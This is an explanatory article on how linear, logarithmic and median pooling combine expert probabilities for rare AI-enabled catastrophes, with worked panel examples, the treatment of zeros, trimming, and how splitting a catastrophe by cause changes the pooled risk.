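# Linear, Logarithmic and Median Pooling of Expert Probabilities That Differ by Orders of Magnitude

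## What are the three pooling rules, and what do they combine?

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities for an event into a single figure, which a government or company can use for planning. The linear pool is the ordinary average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is the geometric mean of the odds, so it multiplies where the linear pool adds. The median pool is the middle probability. The choice between these rules hardly matters when the experts roughly agree, but they often disagree widely about catastrophes.

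Suppose organisers ask a panel how likely an AI-enabled catastrophe is within a year, and the answers run from 0.02% to 2%, a factor of a hundred. The organisers can't test the experts on similar questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, as they could in some fields, because the catastrophe has never happened. Waiting wouldn't help much either, since the probability of ten years without one is 99.8% if the lowest answer is right and still about 82% if the highest is. The nearest substitute is a test on a narrower question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the result of a randomised trial on language models and laboratory skill, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. That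 is some evidence about whom to believe on laboratory skill, but the yearly chance of an epidemic is a very different question.

### One question, asked twice

Whichever formula is used, pooling only makes sense if everyone has answered the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates of the probability of AI "doom" that range from effectively zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives 46%. The paper also notes that many of these people name no timeframe, and that "doom" can mean human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

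Formal studies define the event in advance, but they don't all define the same one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and see the group's earlier answers. It gave more than a million deaths, or a loss above $100 billion, as examples of catastrophic harm over five years. Another study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. Answers from these two studies cannot be pooled together.

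Experts can also discuss their estimates before anyone pools them. In the procedure of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert studies the risk model alone and gives estimates, the organisers lead a discussion of the widest disagreements, and the experts estimate again. The organisers then pool the second-round estimates, which may still differ because the experts don't have to reach consensus or change their numbers.

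Forecasters usually give two probabilities for an AI risk, one with the technology and one without it. In the biorisk study, 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters gave both. The median specialist estimate was 0.3% a year as things stood, and 1.5% if language models had reached several specified capabilities. An AI model's *uplift* is the increase in the probability of a catastrophe due to the model being available. On those medians, it is 1.2 percentage points, or a factor of five. People also use "uplift" for a gain in skill, which is a different quantity. The forecasters in the laboratory study thought that a fivefold uplift in skill would go with only a doubling of the chance of an outbreak.

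An *action threshold* is a level of risk or uplift above which a developer or regulator has said it will act, for instance by holding a model back. The experts on a panel give several estimates, which have to be combined into one number to compare with the threshold.

### Five invented experts

The panel below is invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Experts A to E each give two yearly probabilities of the same catastrophe, one for a world without a certain AI model and one for a world with it.

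| Expert | Without the model | With the model | Odds, with the model | Log-odds, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.02% | 1 to 4,999 | −8.52 |
| B | 0.04% | 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | −7.60 |
| C | 0.02% | 0.05% | 1 to 1,999 | −7.60 |
| D | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| E | 0.2% | 2% | 1 to 49 | −3.89 |

A probability $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects the event. The *odds* are $p/(1-p)$, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 2% becomes 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at 50% and negative below it.

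The panel agrees that the model increases the risk, but A puts the uplift at 0.01 percentage points and E puts it at 1.8. The worked figures below use only the with-model column, where the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest.

### The linear pool

For $n$ experts with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and equal weights, the linear pool is

$$p_{\text{lin}} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}.$$

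The panel's with-model answers add up to 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.62%, so their mean is about 0.52%. This is higher than four of the five experts' answers. E alone contributes 2 of the 2.62 percentage points, so the other four could halve their estimates without changing the mean much.

With unequal weights, each $p_i$ is multiplied by its own weight $w_i$ instead of $1/n$, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025), a philosophical survey, gives the example of three epidemiologists who are 20%, 60% and 70% sure that polio will be gone by 2030. Equal weights give 50%. If the third works on something other than polio and so gets a weight of one fifth, against two fifths for each colleague, the pool drops to 46%. Without test questions, there is seldom a good reason to adjust the weights, so equal weights are the natural default.

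The same formula describes a *mixture*, which gives the probability of the event if exactly one expert is right and $w_i$ is the probability that it is expert $i$. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the linear pool to a 1961 paper by Stone "or even Laplace", which would take it back about two centuries.

### The logarithmic pool

A's 0.02% and D's 0.5% are both very close to zero as probabilities, but their odds differ by a factor of 25. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, works on odds. If a piece of evidence is ten times more probable when the event is going to happen than when it isn't (a *likelihood ratio* of 10), it multiplies the odds by 10 and adds 2.3 to the log-odds, wherever they started. Log-odds therefore behave like a running total of evidence, and *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) accordingly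 interprets the logarithmic pool as an average of the experts' evidence.

For a yes-or-no event with equal weights, the rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, meaning that it multiplies the $n$ odds together and takes the $n$-th root:

$$\frac{p_{\text{log}}}{1-p_{\text{log}}} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}.$$

It is easier to average the log-odds and convert back, which gives the same result. The five log-odds in the table sum to −32.90, so their mean is −6.58. Raising $e$ to that power gives odds of 0.00139, about 1 to 720. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.14%, just over a quarter of the linear pool.

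In a more extreme case, one expert says 0.1% and the other says 50%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* puts their logarithmic pool at about 3%, while their plain average is 25%.

The geometric mean is applied to odds because the geometric means of the probabilities for an event and its opposite do not sum to one. Elkin and Pettigrew show this with the epidemiologists. The geometric mean of their probabilities for eradication, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, is 0.438. For the opposite event, the geometric mean of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 is 0.458. The two add up to 0.896, about a tenth short of one. Dividing each by their sum normalises them and gives 0.489 for eradication. The geometric mean of the odds gives the same probability, because it equals the ratio of the two raw figures.

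In the five-expert panel, the raw geometric means are 0.1380% for the catastrophe and 99.473% for its absence, which sum to 99.611%. Normalising raises the first to 0.1385%, so skipping this step for a rare event still gives nearly the right probability for the event itself.

Normalising also lets the rule handle more than two outcomes. If expert $i$ gives outcome $k$ the probability $p_i(k)$, then

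$$p_{\text{log}}(k) = \frac{p_1(k)^{1/n} \times \dots \times p_n(k)^{1/n}}{\sum_j p_1(j)^{1/n} \times \dots \times p_n(j)^{1/n}},$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the outcomes $j$. General weights replace the exponents $1/n$ with $w_1, \dots, w_n$, again with a total of one. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) has a playful example with a monster under one of three beds. Suppose one expert's probabilities for the beds are 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%, and another's are 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The geometric means are about 0.014, 0.014 and 0.500, and dividing by their sum gives 2.7%, 2.7% and 94.6%. Each expert has all but ruled out a different bed, and the multiplication preserves both exclusions. A linear pool leaves the third bed at 49.98% and gives the other two about a quarter each.

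Because the logarithmic rule is so sensitive to small numbers, Dietrich and List restrict it to experts who give every outcome a probability above zero. Otherwise, each outcome might have some expert who rules it out, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

The origin of the logarithmic pool is unclear. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, the standard early survey, traced it to an unpublished 1972 manuscript by Michael Bacharach, who credited Peter Hammond. According to Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, no copy of the manuscript, or of whatever Hammond communicated, seems to survive. Some later writers instead cite a 1968 paper by Winkler, but Wallis found that it does not mention the rule.

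### The median pool

The median pool is the middle answer when the experts' answers are put in order. The panel's answers, in order, are 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.5% and 2%, so the pool is 0.05%. With an even number of experts, the usual convention is to average the two middle answers, so for a panel of two the median pool is the same as the linear pool. With unequal weights, the median pool is the answer at which the total weight, added up from the lowest answer, first passes a half. With an odd number of experts, the result is the same in probabilities, odds or log-odds, because all three put the experts in the same order.

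The three rules give 0.52%, 0.14% and 0.05% a year for the same five answers, or roughly 1 in 190, 1 in 720 and 1 in 2,000. Real surveys show similar gaps. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

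The best-known case for the median comes from the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes his short 1907 paper, "One Vote, One Value", about juries assessing damages and committees choosing a sum of money. Galton argued that each member should have equal authority, and that an average violates this because it "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". In the chapter *Statistical Investigations*, Pearson adds the voting argument that a majority would reject any figure other than the median as too high or too low. In the invented panel, four of the five members would reject 0.52% as too high, and three would reject 0.14%.

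However, this argument is about how to share out votes and doesn't establish that the middle answer is nearer the truth. The analogy with a jury is also weak, because a juror who wants absurd damages probably knows nothing that the others don't, while an expert who says 2% where colleagues say 0.05% may be unreliable or may have noticed something they missed.

### Judging a rule by axioms

Dietrich and List distinguish two ways to justify a pooled opinion. A procedural justification is that it represents the group fairly, which was Galton's concern, and an epistemic justification is that it reflects the evidence and tracks the truth. A panel that reports the spread of opinion to a minister may care mainly about fairness, while a panel whose number triggers a safety measure presumably cares more about being right.

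Without a record of past accuracy, theorists have mostly compared rules by the *axiomatic method*. They list properties that a good rule should have, called axioms, and prove which formulas have them. One axiom, *unanimity*, requires that if all the experts hold the same probabilities, the pool should match them. All three rules satisfy unanimity for a single yes-or-no event, so that axiom alone doesn't distinguish them. Dietrich and List note that for events with more than two possible outcomes, one further axiom eliminates all but the linear pools.

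The axiomatic method lets people argue about one property at a time instead of judging a whole formula. A set of axioms may be satisfied by exactly one family of rules, by several, or by none, and the last case is common. Elkin and Pettigrew describe their own axioms as more of a wish list than a coherent set of demands, and the linear and logarithmic pools each fail some of them. An axiom can also be wrong for the situation. Dietrich and List give the example of experts who all arrive at 90% from separate private evidence. Their combined evidence supports a figure above 90%, so a rule that returns 90% discards some of it.

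The three pooling rules need only the experts' probabilities and a set of weights, which is a large part of why people use them. A decision-maker could instead treat each expert's probability as evidence and update on it with Bayes' rule, but this more ambitious approach requires a model of how the experts err and how much of their information they share.

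## How far apart do the rules land as disagreement grows?

The rules combined the five invented experts' probabilities into 0.52%, 0.14% or 0.05%, and the gap between such results depends mostly on how much the experts disagree. If two experts give small probabilities that differ by a factor of two, their linear pool is only 6% higher than their logarithmic pool. If the probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, the linear pool is about fifty times as high as the logarithmic pool.

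### Two experts

Suppose one expert gives a small probability $p$ and another gives $r$ times as much. The linear pool is halfway between them, at $p(1+r)/2$. For a rare event, the logarithmic pool is close to the geometric mean of the two answers, $\sqrt{p \times rp} = p\sqrt{r}$. Dividing the first by the second cancels $p$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{lin}}}{p_{\text{log}}} \approx \frac{1+r}{2\sqrt{r}}.$$

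The gap therefore depends only on the ratio between the answers, as long as both are small. Experts A and E, at 0.02% and 2%, differ by a factor of 100. Their linear pool is 1.01% and their logarithmic pool is 0.20%, about five times lower, matching the formula. For large $r$ the gap is roughly $\sqrt{r}/2$, so it grows tenfold each time the disagreement grows a hundredfold. The linear pool of two answers is always at least half the higher one, while the logarithmic pool keeps falling as the lower answer falls.

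### A large panel

With many experts, the gap also depends on how the answers are distributed between the extremes. A convenient assumption is that they are log-normal, which means that the natural logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, with some mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The geometric mean of the answers is then $e^{\mu}$. So is the median, because the curve is symmetric. The arithmetic mean is $e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$, a standard result, so

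$$\frac{p_{\text{lin}}}{p_{\text{log}}} \approx e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

The central 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. If the central 90% of experts span a factor of 100, whose natural logarithm is 4.61, then $\sigma$ is 4.61/3.29 = 1.4 and the gap is a factor of about 2.7.

| Factor between low and high answers | Gap, two experts | Gap, large panel (factor spans the central 90%) |
|---|---|---|
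| 10 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 50 |

The two columns happen to meet at 10,000. Beyond that, the large panel has the wider gap because $\sigma$ is squared in the exponent. The formula fails once the upper tail of the curve reaches probabilities near one.

A few experts account for most of this gap. Under the log-normal assumption, half of the linear pool comes from experts more than $\sigma$ standard deviations above the median on the log scale. When $\sigma$ is 1.4, that is about one expert in twelve. When it is 2.8, as in the last row, it is about one in 390. At this level of disagreement, the linear pool depends heavily on which experts are on the panel. A panel of forty drawn from such a population would probably include nobody that far above the median, so its linear pool would usually come out well below the formula's figure, and occasionally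 far above it.

The formula does reasonably well on the invented panel, even though five answers hardly form a bell curve. The standard deviation of the panel's log answers is 1.7, for which the formula predicts a gap of 4.3. The actual gap is 3.8.

### Between 10% and 90%

Forecasters who mostly deal with elections or the weather may never notice how far apart the rules can land. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* has an example in which three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35%, the logarithmic pool is about 31% and the median is 25%. If every answer lies between 10% and 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools differ by at most about 7 percentage points, or a factor of 1.3, whatever the size of the panel or the weights.

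Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds give similar results for moderate probabilities, where the two scales rise almost in step. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and going from 10% to 20% adds 0.8. The results are very different near zero, where large differences in odds correspond to small differences in probability. Going from 0.1% to 10.1%, which is also ten percentage points, adds 4.7 to the log-odds.

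*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* points out that random error tends to push an average probability towards 50%, because the probability scale is compressed at its ends. Suppose experts would all say 0.05% on careful reflection, but half of them err tenfold upwards and half tenfold downwards. Their answers of 0.5% and 0.005% average about 0.25%, five times too high. The paper says that the median avoids this problem, and that the mean of the log-odds arguably does too.

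### How much one expert can move each pool

The table below changes one thing at a time in the five-expert panel.

| Change | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52% | 0.14% | 0.05% |
| A goes from 0.02% to 0.002% | 0.52% | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| E goes from 2% to 20% | 4.1% | 0.23% | 0.05% |
| E leaves | 0.16% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| A leaves | 0.65% | 0.22% | 0.28% |
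| C goes from 0.05% to 0.5% | 0.61% | 0.22% | 0.5% |

In the linear pool, an expert's influence is proportional to the probability they give. A supplies less than 1% of the total, so cutting A's probability tenfold only moves the pool from 0.524% to 0.520%. If A's probability fell to one in a billion, the pool would still round to 0.52%.

The logarithmic pool gives every expert the same influence. Multiplying any one small answer by $k$ multiplies the pool by about $k^{1/n}$, so with five experts, a tenfold change in one answer raises or lowers the pool by a factor of 1.58. The logarithmic pool is therefore much less sensitive to E than the linear pool is, and much more sensitive to A. If A's answer fell to one in a billion, the pool would fall to about 0.012%, less than a tenth of its original value. Whether A's answer should have that much influence depends on what A knows.

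An expert who is nearly certain of the catastrophe has the same effect in the opposite direction. If E moved from 90% to 99.9%, the linear pool would rise only from 18% to 20%, but the logarithmic pool would more than double, from 0.47% to 1.2%, because the change multiplies E's odds by 111.

### When someone says zero

The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' odds, so if one expert answers exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others answer. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and treats it as an advantage, since each member can block an outcome it detests. The veto is much less desirable for a panel estimating a risk, because an expert who writes 0% may just mean "too small to bother with".

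The linear pool has the opposite problem, because it can never be lower than the highest answer divided by the number of experts. If E says 2%, the pool for a panel of five can't go below 0.4%, even if the other four say zero. In a panel of a hundred, a single answer of 50% keeps the pool at 0.5% or more.

Both complaints came up in the debate over Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which used geometric means of odds and put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Critics objected that a single survey answer of 0% would have reduced the estimate to zero. Defenders replied that the arithmetic mean gives just as much undue weight to the highest answer, and that anyone who answers 0% isn't taking the question seriously and can be left out. That reply is reasonable, but someone then has to decide how close to zero an answer can be before it is left out too.

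If one expert says 0 and another says 1, the logarithmic pool is undefined. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that software that returns 50% in this case is applying a convention, not the rule. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines forecasts from language models, adopts this convention for every rule it tests, so 98 experts at 0.1%, one at 0 and one at 1 would produce a pooled forecast of 50%. It also returns 0 whenever some forecast is 0 and none is 1.

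Zeros are common in real data. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, collected forecasts from more than 2,300 people on 166 geopolitical questions, and every question received forecasts of both 0 and 1. Forecasters answered to two decimal places, so someone who believed the probability was 0.002 had to choose between 0.00 and 0.01.

### Floors

The usual fix is to replace any zero with a small number, called a floor, and any answer of one with a matching ceiling. Satopää and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.99, and cite earlier work that used 0.02 and 0.98. They found that their results changed little across reasonable choices of these values. But they scored accuracy mainly by squared error, which hardly distinguishes 0.3% from 0.01%, and a floor of 1%, though low for a geopolitical question, is high for a catastrophe.

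The next table shows what happens to the invented panel if A answers zero and the organisers replace the zero with various floors.

| A's zero becomes | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.72% | 0.30% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.54% | 0.19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.52% | 0.12% | 0.05% |
| 0.0001% | 0.52% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| One in a billion | 0.52% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

With the floor at 1%, changing A's estimate from 0.02% to zero *raises* the logarithmic pool from 0.14% to 0.30%, because the floor replaces the lowest estimate in the group with the second highest. Lower floors avoid this absurdity, but none in the table is obviously right, and the logarithmic pool varies by a factor of 25 between the first row and the last. In general, if $z$ of $n$ experts say zero, each tenfold reduction of the floor divides the pool by about $10^{z/n}$. The choice of floor therefore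 matters little when one forecaster among several hundred says zero, but when one among five does, the pool partly reflects the organisers' own opinion about how small a probability can be.

Satopää and colleagues also describe the practice of discarding every answer outside a fixed interval, such as 0.1% to 99.9%. On the original panel, this would remove A, B and C. The logarithmic pool of the remaining two is 1.0%, seven times the pool of all five.

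### Trimming and winsorizing

Other repairs take the cut-offs from the panel's own answers. *Credibility Theory Based on Winsorizing* (2023), a paper on insurance losses, defines the two common methods. *Trimming* excludes outliers, and *winsorizing* resets them to a chosen percentile of the data. Either can be combined with any pooling rule. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes a "trimmed opinion pool" that removes some forecasts before taking a linear pool of the rest.

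Trimming one expert from each end of the invented panel leaves 0.05%, 0.05% and 0.5%. The linear pool falls to 0.20% and the logarithmic pool to 0.11%. Winsorizing instead, by moving A up to B's answer and E down to D's, gives a linear pool of 0.23% and a logarithmic pool of 0.13%. Either way, the linear pool is now a little under twice the logarithmic pool, down from nearly four times. Trimming two experts from each end leaves only the median, so the median pool is the extreme case of trimming.

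Both methods also remove a single zero, so nobody has to make up a minimum probability to replace it. But if two experts say zero and the organisers trim only one estimate from each end, the logarithmic pool is still zero.

Removing the same number of experts from each end can move a logarithmic pool a long way. In March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) pooled eight forecasts of the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. Using the geometric mean of odds, the group got 3.1 micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death) with all eight forecasts and 24 without the highest and lowest. It adopted the second figure because the outliers were so extreme. The forecasts ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 micromorts. The highest was about five times the trimmed pool and the lowest was 240,000 times smaller than it, so on a logarithmic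 scale the trimming removed far more from below than from above. A linear pool would have moved the other way, because the lowest forecast adds almost nothing to the total.

### Where a median jumps

The median pool is stable against extreme answers, but it can be very unstable when there is a gap near the middle. In the five-expert panel, E could say 20%, or leave, without changing the median. But the next answer above the median of 0.05% is 0.5%. If C moves from 0.05% to 0.5%, the median rises tenfold, while the linear pool rises by 17% and the logarithmic pool by 59%. If A leaves instead, the median rises from 0.05% to 0.28%, even though the remaining experts haven't changed their answers.

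The effect is largest when a panel splits into two camps. Suppose 51 experts say 0.01% and 50 say 1%. The median is 0.01%. If one expert in the larger camp switches to 1%, the median rises a hundredfold to 1%. The same switch moves the linear pool from 0.50% to 0.51% and leaves the logarithmic pool at about 0.10%. Organisers who recruit from two communities that disagree, such as specialists and generalist forecasters, can therefore determine the median by inviting a few more people from one than from the other.

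An evenly split panel has no single middle answer, so its median depends on the two middle answers and how they are averaged. With 50 experts in each camp, the usual convention of averaging the two probabilities gives 0.505%, while averaging their log-odds gives 0.10%. The definition of a median doesn't favour either method. The results differ by a factor of five, the same as for a panel of just two experts who disagree by a factor of 100, because the other 98 answers don't affect the median.

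## Does the pooled risk change when a catastrophe is split into its causes?

Under the logarithmic and median rules, organisers can change the pooled risk by splitting the catastrophe into more or fewer causes, even if the panel and its opinions stay the same.

Suppose three specialists each study one way AI could cause a catastrophe: an engineered pandemic, a cyberattack, or the loss of human control over an AI system. For simplicity, assume every catastrophe has exactly one of these causes. Each specialist assigns a probability of 1% a year to the cause they study and 0.01% to each of the other two, so all three put the total at 1.02%.

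| | Pandemic | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic specialist | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1.02% |
| Cyber specialist | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% | 1.02% |
| Control specialist | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 1.02% |
| Linear pool of each cause, then sum | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.34% | 1.02% |
| Logarithmic pool of each cause, then sum | 0.047% | 0.047% | 0.047% | 0.14% |
| Median pool of each cause, then sum | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

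If the organisers ask only for the total, all three specialists answer 1.02%, so every rule returns 1.02%. If the organisers instead pool the answers for each cause and add up the results, the linear pool still gives 1.02%, but the logarithmic pool gives a total about seven times lower. For each cause, one specialist's odds are 1 to 99 and the other two specialists' odds are 1 to 9,999, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 2,150, or 0.047%. The median for each cause is 0.01%, so the medians add up to 34 times less than the agreed total.

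Intermediate groupings give other answers. If the organisers group pandemics and cyberattacks as "misuse", the specialists' probabilities for misuse are 1.01%, 1.01% and 0.02%, and those for loss of control are unchanged.

| Categories | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| Misuse and loss of control | 1.02% | 0.32% | 1.02% |
| All three causes | 1.02% | 0.14% | 0.03% |

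### Marginalization and eventwise independence

*Marginalization* is the requirement that pooling gives the same answer whether the organisers merge outcomes before or after pooling. Of the three rules, only the linear pool meets it in the example.

*Eventwise independence* requires that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the experts' probabilities for that event. For example, the experts' views on hail should not affect the pooled probability of snow. Dietrich and List describe the underlying idea as democratic, in that opinions on an issue settle only that issue.

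The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that eventwise independence and marginalization are equivalent. Under eventwise independence, the pooled probability of "catastrophe" depends only on the experts' totals, which are the same whether or not the causes are listed, so marginalization holds. Conversely, if marginalization holds, merging every outcome outside an event into a single outcome, "not the event", leaves the event's pooled probability unchanged. On this shortened list, each expert's whole opinion is one number, the probability of the event, so the pooled probability can depend only on those numbers.

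### Why only weighted averages pass

Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that very few rules meet this requirement. Linear pools are the only rules that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity when there are at least three possible outcomes, the experts may hold any probabilities, and the pool must itself be a proper set of probabilities. Instead of unanimity, the original proofs used *zero preservation*, which requires the pool to give zero probability to any outcome that every expert gives zero. Lehrer and Wagner (1983), in *Probability Amalgamation and the Independence Issue*, point out that zero preservation amounts to preserving the experts' shared belief that two things can't both happen.

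The proof uses the fact that probabilities must add up to 1. Let A, B and C be three exclusive outcomes, one of which must occur. Let $x$ be the list of the experts' probabilities for an outcome, and let $D_A(x)$ be the pooled probability of A. Eventwise independence lets us write $D_A(x)$ without mentioning B or C.

Suppose first that the experts give $x$ to A, nothing to B and the remainder to C. The pool for B is zero, so

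$$D_A(x) + D_C(1-x) = 1.$$

If the experts swap their opinions about A and B, the same reasoning gives $D_B(x) + D_C(1-x) = 1$. So $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the same formula, and repeating the swap with other pairs shows that the same formula $D$ applies to every outcome.

Now let the experts give $x$ to A, $y$ to B and the remainder to C. The three pooled figures must again sum to one. If the experts then move everything they gave B over to A, the pool for C can't change, because nobody's opinion of C has changed. The pool for A must therefore absorb exactly what B lost:

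$$D(x+y) = D(x) + D(y).$$

This equation implies that $D$ is a sum of functions, one for each expert, and that each function is additive in the same way. The only additive functions that never go negative are straight lines through zero, $w_i x_i$. The pool must equal one when every expert is certain of A, so the weights $w_i$ sum to one and the pool is a weighted average. The same argument works for more than three outcomes if every expert gives the extra outcomes probability zero.

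If the organisers keep marginalization but give up unanimity and zero preservation, the pooling formula must still be linear, but it may also include a fixed distribution that nobody on the panel holds, such as a historical base rate.

The median and logarithmic pools fail different conditions of the theorem, so it doesn't apply to them. The median for each outcome depends only on the answers for that outcome, as eventwise independence requires, but the medians may not add up to 100%. The specialists' medians are 0.01% for each of the three causes and 98.98% for no catastrophe, which add up to 99.01%. The logarithmic pool can also give a sum other than 100% if the organisers apply it to each event separately. Normalising over the whole list fixes the sum, but then the pool for each outcome depends on the answers for all the others. In the example, normalising over the four outcomes hardly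 changes the results, and the total risk of catastrophe is still 0.14%.

### Which way the answer moves

Splitting a catastrophe into causes can lower its logarithmic pool or leave it alone, but can never raise it. For two experts, one giving $a$ and $c$ to two causes and the other giving $b$ and $d$, the reason is the inequality

$$\sqrt{ab} + \sqrt{cd} \le \sqrt{(a+c)(b+d)}.$$

The left side pools each cause and then adds, and the right side adds each expert's causes and then pools. The two are equal only if the experts divide their totals between the causes in the same proportions. Hölder's inequality extends this to any number of experts and causes. Splitting therefore lowers the pooled risk when experts disagree about where the risk comes from, whether or not they agree about its size. If the organisers keep splitting until the scenarios each expert considers most likely are ones that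 some colleague considers almost impossible, the pooled risk falls towards zero.

Elkin and Pettigrew give a mild example of this. Two forecasters both put the chance of rain at 50%, but one thinks heavy rain is twice as likely as light rain and the other thinks the reverse. Logarithmic pooling gives a 50% chance of rain if the options are rain and no rain, but 48.5% if they are heavy rain, light rain and no rain.

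Splitting the no-catastrophe outcome instead raises the pooled risk. Suppose the organisers ask the three specialists for the total risk of catastrophe, but divide the years without a catastrophe into those with a recession and those with no recession. Two of the specialists think 10% of such years would have a recession, and the third thinks 90% would. This disagreement about the economy raises the logarithmic pool for a catastrophe from 1.02% to 1.58%, though none of the specialists thinks the risk is higher than 1.02%.

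Splitting a catastrophe into its causes can raise or lower the pooled risk when the median is used. For example, one expert might give two causes 0.5% each, a second might give them 0.5% and 0.01%, and a third 0.01% and 0.5%. The median of the experts' totals is 0.51%, but the medians for the separate causes add up to 1%.

### Mennen's example

The conflict between geometric pooling and addition is easier to see when the events aren't rare. Alex Mennen, in the online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds*, imagines three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The odds for every event are then 1 to 1, 1 to 3 and 1 to 3, and their geometric mean is about 1 to 2.1, or 32.5%. The pooled probabilities of the three events add up to 97.4% instead of 100%. If two of the events are called A and B,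 pooling "A or B" as a single event gives 67.5%, while adding the pooled probabilities of A and B gives 65%.

Some readers replied that the organisers should normalise, which gives each event a third. One argued that the geometric mean breaks no law of probability, because "exactly one of these will happen" is background knowledge that the organisers still have to apply to the separate results. Mennen answered that the probability of A then depends on which other questions someone has asked. It is 32.5% if the experts consider only A, and 33.3% if they consider B and C as well. Asking about B and C can raise the figure for A or leave it unchanged, but it can't lower it, whatever the experts think. If someone knows in advance that further questions can only raise an estimate, it should have been higher to begin with.

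A commenter on *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* suggested that the incoherence comes from a hidden assumption that every event has a prior probability of 50%, which is impossible for three mutually exclusive events, but later doubted this. The doubt seems right, because if all the experts start from the same prior odds and revise them on different evidence, the geometric mean of their odds keeps that prior, whatever it was. The inequality above explains why the total falls short without any assumption about priors.

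### A single yes-or-no event

None of this counts against the logarithmic or median pool when the only outcomes are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". The proof relied on a third outcome to which the experts could shift probability. With two outcomes, the only constraint is that the pools for the event and its opposite sum to one, and Lehrer and Wagner note that a wide variety of nonlinear rules then satisfy both axioms.

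All three rules studied here are coherent for an event and its opposite. The logarithmic pool is coherent because it uses odds instead of raw probabilities, and the median is coherent because the expert with the middle probability for the event also has the middle probability for its opposite.

So marginalization gives a panel no reason to prefer the linear pool when it answers only one yes-or-no question for one purpose. This exemption is narrow, because almost any catastrophe can be divided by cause, date, country or number of deaths. If a report prints such a breakdown beside the total and uses a logarithmic or median pool, readers may find that the parts don't add up to the total.

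### Who draws up the categories

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence, the requirement that the pooled probability of an event depend only on opinions about that event. It is convenient, since a panel can pool one event at a time. It also protects against manipulation, since nobody can alter the pooled probability of an event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them.

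For a panel on catastrophic risk, the second argument carries more weight. A developer who wanted the three specialists' risk to look small could ask for a breakdown by cause and use the logarithmic pool, which would cut it from 1.02% to 0.14%, while a campaigner who wanted it to look large could insist on the total. Both requests sound reasonable, and neither requires misreporting anyone's opinion. More often, presumably, nobody is trying to influence the result, and the organisers just copy the categories from some existing risk report.

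Organisers can get some of this protection without the linear pool by publishing their categories and pooling rule before they collect any answers. That stops anyone from choosing the categories after seeing the numbers. It doesn't show that the categories were the right ones, and two panels with the same opinions but different categories would still publish different risks.

### Lindley's objection

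The statistician Dennis Lindley rejected marginalization in the 1980s, arguing that merging outcomes before pooling throws information away. Someone who has seen the specialists' separate figures for each cause knows more than someone who has seen only the totals, so the two need not reach the same conclusion.

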